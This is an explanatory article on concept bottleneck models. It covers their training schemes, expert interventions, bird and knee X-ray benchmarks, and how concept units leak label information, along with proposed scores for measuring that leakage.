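# Concept bottleneck models: whether they show where concepts are encoded and expose misleading interpretations

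## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is it supposed to make visible?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two stages. It first estimates a fixed list of concepts that people named in advance, such as "black wing" or "bone spur", and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. The "bottleneck" is the narrow middle layer that holds the estimates, with one unit for each concept.

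*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current name and form. Systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals already predicted attributes first, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. An ordinary network predicts an answer directly from pixels, so a radiologist who disagrees with its grade for a knee X-ray cannot check whether a supposed bone spur was the reason. A CBM outputs a number for "bone spur" that the radiologist can read and change.

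### From a photograph to a species

A concept bottleneck model that sorts birds into 200 species might be given a photograph of a frigatebird, a large black seabird with a long hooked beak. The photograph enters as a grid of colour values. The first part of the network, the concept encoder, turns the grid into a score for each of 112 concepts, for example 0.96 for "black wing", 0.91 for "hooked beak" and 0.03 for "red belly". The second part, the label predictor, receives only these scores and turns them into a score for each species. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, the label predictor is a single linear layer, so each species has one weight for each concept, and its score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Anyone can therefore check how much "hooked beak" added to the score for "frigatebird".

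Suppose a branch hides half the beak, the score for "hooked beak" comes out at 0.2, and the answer is "crow". A birdwatcher can find the low score, overwrite it with 1 and rerun the label predictor, which is called an intervention.

The concept encoder g maps an input x to a list of k numbers, ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f maps that list to a label, ŷ = f(ĉ), so the whole model is f(g(x)). Each concept's number is the value of that concept's unit. Each training example consists of an input x, its true concepts c and its true label y. The concept loss is the sum, over all concepts, of the discrepancy between the predicted and true values. For yes/no concepts the usual measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the encoder gave to the correct answer. A score of 0.96 for a wing that is black gives a loss of 0.04, and a score of 0.2 for a beak that is hooked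 gives a loss of 1.6. The label loss measures the discrepancy between ŷ and y in the same way. Training the encoder against true concepts is called concept supervision.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses, which differ in what the label predictor receives while it learns.

In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts, but in use it receives only predicted ones. In sequential training, the developers train the encoder first, freeze it, and then train the label predictor on the encoder's outputs, including its mistakes. The label predictor can then adapt, for instance by giving little weight to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) presents this as a compromise, because it removes the mismatch between training and use while the encoder still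 learns without using the label. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) still uses sequential training, applying it on top of a frozen image network.

Joint training fits both parts together by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. The label predictor receives the encoder's current predictions, and the label loss is also used to update the encoder. If a slightly different score for "hooked beak" helps to tell two species apart, joint training will move the score, with λ controlling how heavily any resulting concept error is penalised. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model. Using the label loss to train the encoder is one source of leakage, in which a concept unit carries information about the label or other concepts that the true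 concept does not contain.

### What a concept unit holds, and how to overwrite it

The encoder's raw output for a yes/no concept is a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), converts it to a probability: a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and 4 becomes 0.98. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to the probability gives a hard value of 1 or 0. Depending on the CBM, the label predictor receives the logit, the probability or the hard value. For two birds with logits of 2 and 4, the hard values are identical, the probabilities differ slightly and the logits differ a lot. Logits and probabilities, the "soft" values, can therefore give the label predictor more information than a yes or no.

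With hard values or probabilities, an intervention means setting the unit to 1 or 0 and running f again. No finite logit corresponds to certainty, so for logits Koh and colleagues set the unit to the 95th percentile of its training-set logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also changed related bird concepts together, reasoning that an expert who reports a black wing has ruled out a red one.

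An intervention can correct a mistake, and it can also show whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if its score for a narrowed joint were lower. The result describes how the model would respond, not what would happen in the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score could improve the predicted grade, even though making a patient's knee swell would not give the patient arthritis.

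### Looking for concepts in an ordinary network

Without a concept layer, researchers have to search for concepts after training. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys methods for doing this. In network dissection, researchers compare the image regions where one unit responds strongly with the regions that people have labelled with a concept such as "head", and give the unit that name if the overlap is large enough. To find a concept in a whole layer, researchers record the layer's activations for images with and without stripes, for example, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector" for stripes. A probe is, similarly, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations.

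Lee and colleagues repeat a well-known objection to probes. Researchers train the probe separately from the network, so a successful probe may have picked up a correlation that the network never uses. It is also unclear, even when some combination of neurons predicts "bone spur" well, how to alter the activations to change only that concept.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes its label only from its predicted concepts, so overwriting a concept can change the label. An ordinary network with added concept outputs, known as a multitask network, predicts concepts and labels separately from shared layers. Overwriting one of its concept outputs therefore has no effect on the label, even if its concept predictions are accurate.

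### Three meanings of "where"

The question "Where is the concept encoded?" can be about units, the input or the output, and the CBM design addresses each differently.

Developers decide before training which unit should represent each concept, for example by assigning unit 17 to "hooked beak". The architecture only guarantees that the label depends on the photograph through the concept layer as a whole. Concept supervision trains unit 17 to represent hooked beaks, and the usual evidence that this worked is how accurately the unit predicts them in new photographs. Localisation is a stricter requirement, under which the label-relevant information about beaks should be only in the unit that an intervention changes.

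Nothing in f(g(x)) or in either loss requires the score for "hooked beak" to depend on the pixels that show the beak, though one would expect this property, called locality. The encoder has access to the whole picture. If most hooked beaks in the training set appear over water, an encoder that responds to water will predict the concept well.

The label predictor determines which labels a concept affects. If the predictor is linear, a user can read each concept's effect from the weights. If it is a network with several layers, one concept's effect depends on the values of the others, so the user has to find it by intervening on the concept.

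A unit's accuracy doesn't show which part of the image it uses or how much it affects the predicted species. A unit could predict "hooked beak" correctly in 97% of photographs by using the colour of the background, and have almost no influence on the prediction of any species.

### Birds and knees

The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), one of two that recur throughout the research, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) had online workers annotate each photograph with 312 yes/no attributes, in 28 groups such as belly colour, and mark the position of 15 body parts. The part positions make CUB useful for testing locality. Identifying the species was hard at the time, and their baseline named the right one for 10.3% of full photographs.

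The attribute annotations are noisy because each came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and some would call a belly red where others chose reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows were. They then kept the 112 attributes that occurred in at least ten species. Later work often uses this version, in which the species fixes the concept labels exactly. Every photograph of a frigatebird has the same labels, including "hooked beak" when the beak is out of view. Caltech also warns that some CUB photographs appear in ImageNet, a large image collection commonly used for pretraining. Koh and colleagues pretrained their bird encoder on ImageNet, which is a reason to trust comparisons between their models more than the absolute accuracies.

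The other dataset comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running American study of knee osteoarthritis. The US arthritis research institute, NIAMS, lists 4,796 participants, aged 45 to 79 at enrollment, on its *Osteoarthritis Initiative* page. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 of them. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of severity, which they reduced to a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space at different places in the knee. Two X-rays with the same grade can have different concept labels, unlike two photographs of the same bird species. But radiologists use these features to assign the grade, so the task suits a CBM unusually well.

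### The results of 2020

The table gives the errors that Koh and colleagues measured on held-out data. The knee results are root-mean-square errors, in grades for the label and in standard deviations for the concepts, which the experimenters had put on a common scale. The bird results are the share of wrong answers. The standard network has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

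| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

On the knee task, adding the concept layer did not increase error. On the bird task, the paper calls the concept models "competitive", which is fair for the joint model but generous for the other two. Those two misclassified about one more photograph in every fifteen than the standard network did. Most of that gap closed in the joint model, where the label loss could shape the concept scores.

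The probes did clearly worse than the concept units. For birds, the difference is larger than the error rates suggest, because an average concept is present in only about one case in ten, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. On the F1 score, which gives no credit for always predicting "absent", the probes reached 0.77 and the CBMs 0.92.

The knee models also needed less data. A sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the training set matched the standard network. Koh and colleagues sketch an explanation for the simplified case where concepts and labels are noisy linear functions of the input. With k concepts, d input dimensions, and noise variances σ_C² for the concepts and σ_Y² for the label, the ratio of an independent CBM's excess error to a standard model's is at most ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²)/(σ_Y² + σ_C²) as the training set grows. With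 ten concepts, a thousand input dimensions and a label noise variance ten times that of the concepts, the bound is one tenth. The CBM's advantage can therefore be large with a few clean concepts, but shrinks as the concepts become more numerous and noisier.

The experimenters intervened by copying true values from the dataset into the concept layer, rather than asking a live expert. On the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten concepts were corrected, as one would expect, since its label predictor had learned from true concepts. A joint model with a low λ of 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true values, because its units had drifted away from the concepts they were named after.

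Accuracy did not always predict how much interventions would help. When the experimenters replaced the knee model's three-layer label predictor with a linear one, accuracy before intervention stayed about the same, but interventions helped less. The experimenters could not explain why.

On birds, correcting several groups of concepts improved the independent and sequential models but not the joint model, which was the most accurate of the three before intervention. Feeding probabilities instead of logits to the joint model's label predictor made interventions work, but raised its initial error from 19.9% to 22.4%. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they assume that experts make no mistakes and that all members of a species look alike. I would put the second point more strongly, because when the species determines the concept labels, each correction also gives the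 model information about the correct species.

### Entropy and mutual information

We need a measure of information to say what a concept unit contains. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a picture shows one of four equally likely species, the entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes/no questions needed to identify the species. In general, entropy is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

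Let the four species be frigatebird, gull, crow and raven. "Hooked beak" is true of the frigatebird and the gull. Learning its value leaves two candidates, which reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so its mutual information with the species is 1 bit. "Black wing" is true of all but the gull, and its mutual information with the species is 0.81 bits. Together the two concepts provide 1.5 bits, which is less than the sum because they overlap. In this example, every bird without a hooked beak has black wings.

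The two concepts still leave half a bit of uncertainty about the species, because crows and ravens have the same values for both. The photograph may well distinguish them, since ravens are larger, but the concept set is incomplete because it doesn't include size. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) states the condition for completeness as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost nothing about the label Y. The same arithmetic gives a test for leakage. If the number in the "hooked beak" unit supplies more than 1 bit about the species, the excess did not come from the beak concept.

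### The main variants

Concept labels are expensive and concept sets are rarely complete, and most later designs respond to one of these problems.

A post-hoc CBM starts from an already trained network. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) finds a direction in the network's activations for each concept, measures how far each image lies along those directions, and trains a sparse linear label predictor on the results. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from the original network's 70.1% to 52.0%. Adding an optional path from the original activations to the label raised it to 68.0%, but that path bypasses the concepts.

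A label-free CBM is trained without human concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to list features of each class, then trained the concept units to match the scores of CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. Their model reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.1% for the standard network. The meaning of a "hooked beak" unit in such a model depends on how CLIP scores images against that phrase.

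A hybrid CBM adds unnamed units beside the concept units to carry information that the concept list leaves out. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this design in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, and later experiments found that it makes interventions much less effective. Overwriting the value for "hooked beak" doesn't change information about the beak that an unnamed unit carries.

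Concept embedding models give each concept a vector instead of a single number. In *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), the encoder computes two vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the concept's predicted probability. If the model gives "hooked beak" a probability of 0.1 but an expert knows that the beak is hooked, the expert can set the probability to 1, and the label predictor then receives only the "present" vector for that concept. The encoder computes this vector from the photograph, so the vector can still differ from one hooked beak to the next.

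## What does a concept unit encode besides its concept?

The vectors in a concept embedding model plainly leave room for more than a yes or no, and so does a single soft value. Suppose a model has one unit, for "hooked beak", and must predict whether a bird migrates. In this invented dataset, half the birds have hooked beaks, half migrate, and the two facts are unrelated. The unit produces four outputs, each for a quarter of the birds:

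| Hooked beak? | Migrates? | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

Thresholding the unit at 0.5 recovers the concept without error, but the unit's exact value also determines the label, which is whether the bird migrates. The true concept has an entropy of 1 bit and carries no information about migration. The unit has four equally likely values, so it carries 2 bits, one for the concept and one for the label.

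Joint training favors this arrangement. If the unit output only 0.1 and 0.9, its mean concept loss would be 0.105, but the label predictor would do no better than chance, with a label loss of 0.693. With four values, the concept loss rises to 0.164 and the label loss can fall almost to zero. The total loss therefore falls unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, exceeds about 12. A larger λ would not remove the incentive in principle, because outputs of 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99 carry the same 2 bits and add less than a tenth as much concept loss.

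This kind of leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. For a hooked-beaked bird that does not migrate, the unit outputs 0.8 and the model correctly predicts "no". A birdwatcher confirms the beak is hooked and sets the unit to 1. The closest value the label predictor was trained on is 0.9, so the prediction will probably change to "yes", which is wrong.

### One knee concept, almost the whole grade

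Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by making the concept layer too small for the task. They trained each model on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts, and compared it with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives the true value of the same concept. One concept gives limited information about the severity of arthritis, so a model that uses only that concept should predict severity about as accurately as the oracle. The table gives root-mean-square errors in grades.

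| Model | One concept (best to worst of ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

For every concept, the joint models' unit predicted severity with lower error than the oracle, which uses the concept's true value. The lowest error, 0.44, came from a unit nominally assigned to a concept whose true value gave an error of 0.80, and no true concept gave a higher error. That one unit performed almost as well as ten. The task makes this easy because severity lies on a single scale from 0 to 3, so one real number can encode it.

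Independent training did not show the effect because nothing pushes the encoder's output towards the grade, and the label predictor cannot learn what small differences between the encoder's outputs might mean. Sequential training removes the second obstacle by training the label predictor on those outputs. Margeloiu and colleagues judged the sequential models similar to the oracle, but their figures show the sequential models with a small advantage for nine of the ten concepts, between 0.02 and 0.09 of a grade.

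With all ten concepts, the comparison no longer detects leakage, because the oracle's error falls to 0.16, far below that of any CBM. A joint model could leak heavily and still have a higher error than the oracle.

On birds, the same researchers measured how much each concept contributed to the species predictions and compared the pattern with the oracle's. The R² between the two patterns, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. The joint model was therefore giving its concepts an importance quite different from the one they have in the true data. (Their saliency maps raised a separate doubt, about which part of a picture the encoder uses.)

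### How an encoder leaks without seeing the label

Joint training explains why a model would gain from leakage, but Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in sequential models too. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image, and a label predictor given their true values could only guess. The sequential model still reached 69% accuracy, although its encoder was trained without the odd/even labels.

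Their explanation is that the encoder's output preserves part of the layout of the data. An encoder for "is a 4" separates 4s from other digits by a boundary, and its output depends on how far an image lies from that boundary. A 1 and an 8 are both clearly not 4s, but they can lie at different distances and so receive different probabilities. In this experiment, the "is a 4" output correlated at −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and a classifier using that direction alone told odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

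*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler dataset that resembles the four-value example. Its points form four clusters in a plane. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters or the lower two, and the clusters alternate between two labels from bottom to top, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. An encoder trained only on the concept learns, in effect, to measure height, which separates all four clusters. Lockhart and colleagues predicted each point's label from the three training points with the most similar encoder outputs, and accuracy was 86% with probabilities and 50% with thresholded values.

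The amount of leakage also depends on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. In another artificial task from Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential CBM reached 95.9% when its units produced unrestricted numbers and 89.5% when a sigmoid restricted them to between 0 and 1, while a network without concepts reached 99.3%. Most of the CBM's apparent success came from the input's geometry passing through the concept layer almost intact, but a developer who saw only the 95.9% and 99.3% figures might conclude that the concepts explain nearly everything about the task. Similarly, a model's "increased tremor" score may predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremor itself does not in the data.

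### Remedies that did not close the gap

The digit experiment shows that the obvious remedy, training the encoder without the label, is not enough. Mahinpei and colleagues tested two other remedies and discussed a third, thresholding.

If concepts leak because the list is incomplete, adding an unnamed unit might capture the missing information and let the named units encode only their own concepts. One experiment tested this with three independent yes/no concepts and a label that was true when at least two of them were true. A predictor given only two of the concepts knows the label when they agree, which happens half the time, and must guess otherwise, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. A joint CBM with only those two units exceeded 90%. Each unit also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a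 randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means guessing.) Adding an unnamed third unit did not reliably help. Across repeated runs, that unit's AUC for the missing concept averaged 0.4 with a spread of 0.4, and in some runs it encoded information about the two named concepts instead.

The next remedy was concept whitening, which removes correlations between a layer's dimensions and aligns some of them with named concepts. On a task with the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3", the whitened dimensions were uncorrelated, yet Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each concept from any of them. Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so it largely misses a quantity that depends on the unit's output in a zigzag, as can happen in the four-value example. The usual purity checks also reduce each concept's representation to one number, while the label predictor receives the whole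 representation.

Thresholding the outputs removes the fine differences, and this prevented leakage in the four-cluster dataset, but Mahinpei and colleagues warn against treating it as a complete solution. They defined concepts by random cuts through the space of digit images, with no human meaning, and found that the yes/no values of enough such concepts together predicted well whether a digit was odd or even. This information is in the concepts themselves rather than added by an encoder, but the result shows that accurate predictions from yes/no concepts don't prove that the concepts mean anything. Yes/no values can also leak information through an encoder's mistakes. For example, if the encoder misses hooked beaks mainly on one species, a wrong "no" is a clue to that species.

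Thresholding also discards the encoder's uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues proposed running the encoder many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, thresholding each result, and passing on the share of positive results. On the four clusters, accuracy stayed at 50%, as it should. On a variant in which the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two labels, accuracy rose from 52% with ordinary thresholding to 95%. They count this as a success, because uncertainty about the concept helped predict the label. Under the information-based definitions below, it would count as leakage, since the true concept carries no information about the label in that dataset either. Espinosa Zarlenga argues, however, that some leakage is benign when the concept set is incomplete.

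### Two definitions

Mutual information makes it possible to state what "extra" means. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the output of its unit and Y for the label. Espinosa Zarlenga gives two conditions:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The unit supplies more information about the label than the true concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) for some other concept j. The unit supplies more information about another concept than the true concept does.

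In the migration example, the unit carries 1 bit of information about the label and the true concept carries 0 bits, which is task leakage. If the second bit had instead encoded whether the wing was black, and wing colour was unrelated to beak shape, it would be inter-concept leakage.

A concept unit can legitimately encode some information about things other than its concept. Hooked beaks are more common in some species, so even a perfect "hooked beak" unit should carry some information about species. Both definitions therefore compare the unit with the true concept, rather than requiring it to be unrelated to everything else.

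### Scoring each unit

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the two conditions into scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label. Dividing by it puts the score between 0 and 1. A negative difference means that the unit has learned its concept poorly, and the maximum turns it into 0. The score for a whole model is the average over its concepts.

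In the migration example, the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible. Realistic scores look much smaller. With 200 equally common bird species, the species label has an entropy of 7.6 bits, so a unit that leaks a full bit about the species scores only 0.13.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares pairs of units with the corresponding pairs of true concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

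If a "hooked beak" unit with 2 bits also encodes an unrelated wing colour, and the wing unit encodes only that colour, in 1 bit, the two units share 1 bit and the score is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Parisini and colleagues had to estimate these quantities from the distances between each example and its three nearest neighbours, because a trained network's outputs are continuous and the number of examples is limited. They then compared the scores with how much leakage harms interventions. For each model, they replaced every predicted concept with its true value and measured how far accuracy fell short of that of a label predictor of the same kind trained on true concepts.

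Two models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes show why accuracy is a poor substitute for the CTL and ICL scores. One was trained with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the experimenters replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, while the model with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points. The CTL and ICL scores also differed between the two models.

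Across six artificial datasets, the CUB birds and a set of skin-lesion images, the correlation between CTL and the intervention shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. ICL's correlation with the shortfall ranged from 0.41 to 0.86, with weaker significance. These correlations are useful but not tight. For skin lesions, where the correlation was 0.49, CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall between models.

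An older measure, the oracle impurity score, trains a small network for each pair of concepts to predict one concept from the other's unit. Parisini and colleagues found that the score varied widely when they recomputed it on the same model. They also found that it was well above zero even for independently trained models with hard concepts, where CTL and ICL were close to zero. A related score for groups of units, the niche impurity score, tended to fall as leakage rose. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still relies on both older scores to claim that it reduced leakage, so the claim is difficult to judge.

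### What makes leakage worse

Parisini and colleagues varied one design choice at a time and measured leakage with their scores. Leakage fell as λ increased but levelled off above zero, and at very high values of λ some models began to leak more or failed to learn the task. Units that output logits leaked more than units that output probabilities, even with strong concept supervision.

Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using an overly simple label predictor increased it in 7 of 9. If the label depends on a combination of concepts that a linear predictor cannot express, the encoder can compute the combination itself and place the result in the concept units. So when someone chooses a linear predictor because its weights are easy to read, the weights may be readable because the units no longer hold just their concepts.

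Mutual information estimates shift with the number of dimensions, so for concept embedding models, subtracting the estimate for a yes/no concept from the estimate for a 16-number vector would mix leakage with estimation error. Parisini and colleagues instead compared embedding models with one another. Label accuracy rose with the amount of label information in the vectors and was largely unrelated to concept accuracy. Stronger concept supervision also increased the information each vector held about other concepts, the reverse of its effect when each concept was represented by a single number.

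They also found that, in the bird models and one artificial dataset, embedding models trained with interventions had more label information in the vector for a concept's true state than in the vector for its false state. An expert who corrects a concept to true therefore also selects the vector that carries more label information. Good performance under intervention does not rule out leakage in these models, though it would be reassuring in an ordinary CBM.

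### Scoring the whole layer

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure how much the whole set of unit outputs ĉ adds about the label once all the true concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

To estimate this, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the unit outputs together. Each classifier's average cross-entropy on new examples estimates the remaining uncertainty about the label, and their difference is the leakage. In the migration example, the first classifier does no better than chance, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty, and the second leaves none. The measure therefore gives 1 bit, in agreement with CTL.

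The two approaches can also disagree. If the "hooked beak" unit also encodes the black-wing concept, CTL may rise because the unit carries more information about the species than a beak does. Makonnen and colleagues' measure stays at zero because the true wing concept already supplies that information. Two units can also each look uninformative alone but reveal the label in combination. The whole-layer measure can detect this, but CTL misses it.

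The whole-layer measure can also miss what individual units leak on the standard bird data. After the majority vote, the 112 true concepts identify the species almost perfectly, so H(y | c) is close to zero. The measured leakage can't exceed H(y | c), whatever the individual units contain.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their estimator on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. They built the true concepts from some of the input features, mixed other features into the simulated unit outputs, and made the label depend on both. The estimate should have fallen as they left fewer features available to leak, and it did in nearly all settings. Of the classifiers they tried, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, followed this trend most reliably. A simple neural network became erratic with noisy data, and random forests, which also use decision trees, often gave estimates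 that barely changed.

Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for mutual information. This happens when the classifier with more inputs predicts worse than the one with fewer, usually because it has too little data to learn from the extra inputs. Overconfidence also distorts the estimates, because confident mistakes add heavily to the cross-entropy. The experimenters therefore rescaled each classifier's confidence to match its accuracy before comparing the two. Even so, cross-entropy tends to overstate the remaining uncertainty by an unknown amount, so the difference between two cross-entropies can be too high or too low. The estimates are better suited to ranking models than to measuring how many bits leak.

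In a preliminary test on a jointly trained CBM, still with artificial data, estimated leakage fell as λ rose. Parisini and colleagues found the same with a different estimator.

### The scores in use

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) adopted CTL in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests meant to become standard. They found more leakage with soft concepts than with hard ones, and less when developers aimed for higher concept accuracy. But hard models often had lower label accuracy and were harder to train. Later designs such as Minimal CBMs try to avoid this trade-off by penalising the extra information directly.

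A low CTL is reassuring only if the label prediction depends on the units being measured. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary CBM and 0.002 for an energy-based model, which scores how well an image, its concepts and a label fit together. But the energy-based model had predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept outputs did not need to carry label information.

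### Shuffled concepts and revealed concepts

The model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses yes/no concepts and groups images by typical combinations of them, so correcting one concept also updates the others. Park used two tests that don't require estimating mutual information to check whether these links between concepts had created a new route for leakage.

In the first test, Park gave each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, and retrained the models. Shuffling preserves how often each label occurs and in which combinations, but the labels no longer describe the image. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should drop to chance accuracy, which is 1% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The latent-class model and a hard CBM both scored 1%. A stochastic CBM, which treats the concept logits as correlated random quantities,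 scored 5%. A label-free CBM, trained on shuffled CLIP scores, reached 65%, about the same as with the real scores.

The label-free result resembles the digit experiment on a larger scale. The model had up to 892 continuous concept outputs computed from a frozen image network, and even meaningless outputs can pass on most of what that network extracts from a picture. The test shows how much information a design can carry without meaningful concepts, but it does not measure how much of the real model's accuracy comes from leakage, because training on correct concept scores may produce different units.

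The second test compares a model's accuracy using its own concept predictions with its accuracy using the true concepts. If the label predictor uses the concepts for what they mean, the true values should raise accuracy. They did for the latent-class, hard and stochastic models, but they sharply lowered it for the label-free model. In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, revealing 50 of 143 concepts lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 87% to 78% and raised a hard CBM's from 87% to 89%.

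Part of that drop may come from the inserted "true" values rather than from leakage. A label-free unit has no natural value for "present", so Park inserted the unit's average output over training images with the same concept label. A layer filled with these averages may be unlike any input the label predictor was trained on. The "true" values also came from CLIP, not from people. But the label-free model also failed the shuffling test, so leakage is still the most likely main cause.

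### Where bird models put the extra information

Experiments with CUB suggest that leakage does not take an arbitrary form in each model, even though many different codes would serve equally well. The experiments used the original annotations without the majority vote, so two birds of one species could have different concept labels. Joint models identified the species in about 70% of photographs and sequential models in about 40%. When the annotated concepts replaced the predicted ones, accuracy fell to about 15% for the joint models and about 30% for the sequential ones, which suggests that much of the joint models' advantage came from leakage.

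The experimenter then passed one joint model's concept outputs to another's label predictor. Both models had started from the same pretrained image network, but with different random values in their concept layers. The swap barely reduced accuracy, so the second predictor could use most of the first model's extra information. A sequential label predictor even did better with a joint encoder's outputs than with the outputs it had been trained on. Freezing the label predictor would therefore not necessarily prevent leakage, because an encoder can convey a good deal of extra information by changing when it predicts ordinary concepts.

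The similarity weakened when the two models used very different values of λ and disappeared when they did not share a pretrained network. Models without pretraining were also much less accurate, so it is unclear how much of the similarity is due to pretraining. These are interim results from a single series of experiments.

The extra information was mostly in the units for low-entropy concepts, usually those that are nearly always absent. In a unit-by-unit comparison, joint and sequential models differed most on these concepts, although the strength of the pattern varied between models. A concept present in 2% of photographs has an entropy of 0.14 bits, so its unit carries little information about the concept and has plenty of unused range. Anyone reading the concept layer would interpret outputs of 0.01 for one bird and 0.04 for another as "absent", but the label predictor can treat the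 two values differently.

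## Can compression make each unit encode only its concept?

Units have so much unused range because a concept layer has few units but doesn't limit how much each can encode. A bird model's 112 units are few compared with a photograph's pixels, but each usually outputs a 32-bit number. Together they can hold 3,584 bits, while naming one of 200 species takes about 7.6 bits. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that ordinary CBMs have no true bottleneck, because training a unit to predict its concept does not stop it from encoding other things.

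Some concept layers barely restrict the information that passes through them. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a "linearity problem" that lets recent CBMs bypass the concept layer entirely. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one. If a model computes 800 concept scores as weighted sums of 500 image features, and then computes the labels as weighted sums of those scores, the second step can usually undo the first and recover every feature. The names of the concepts then make little difference to accuracy. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports that CBMs trained on random words still score far above chance, even with a limit on how many concepts may contribute to each decision.

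### Sufficient and minimal units

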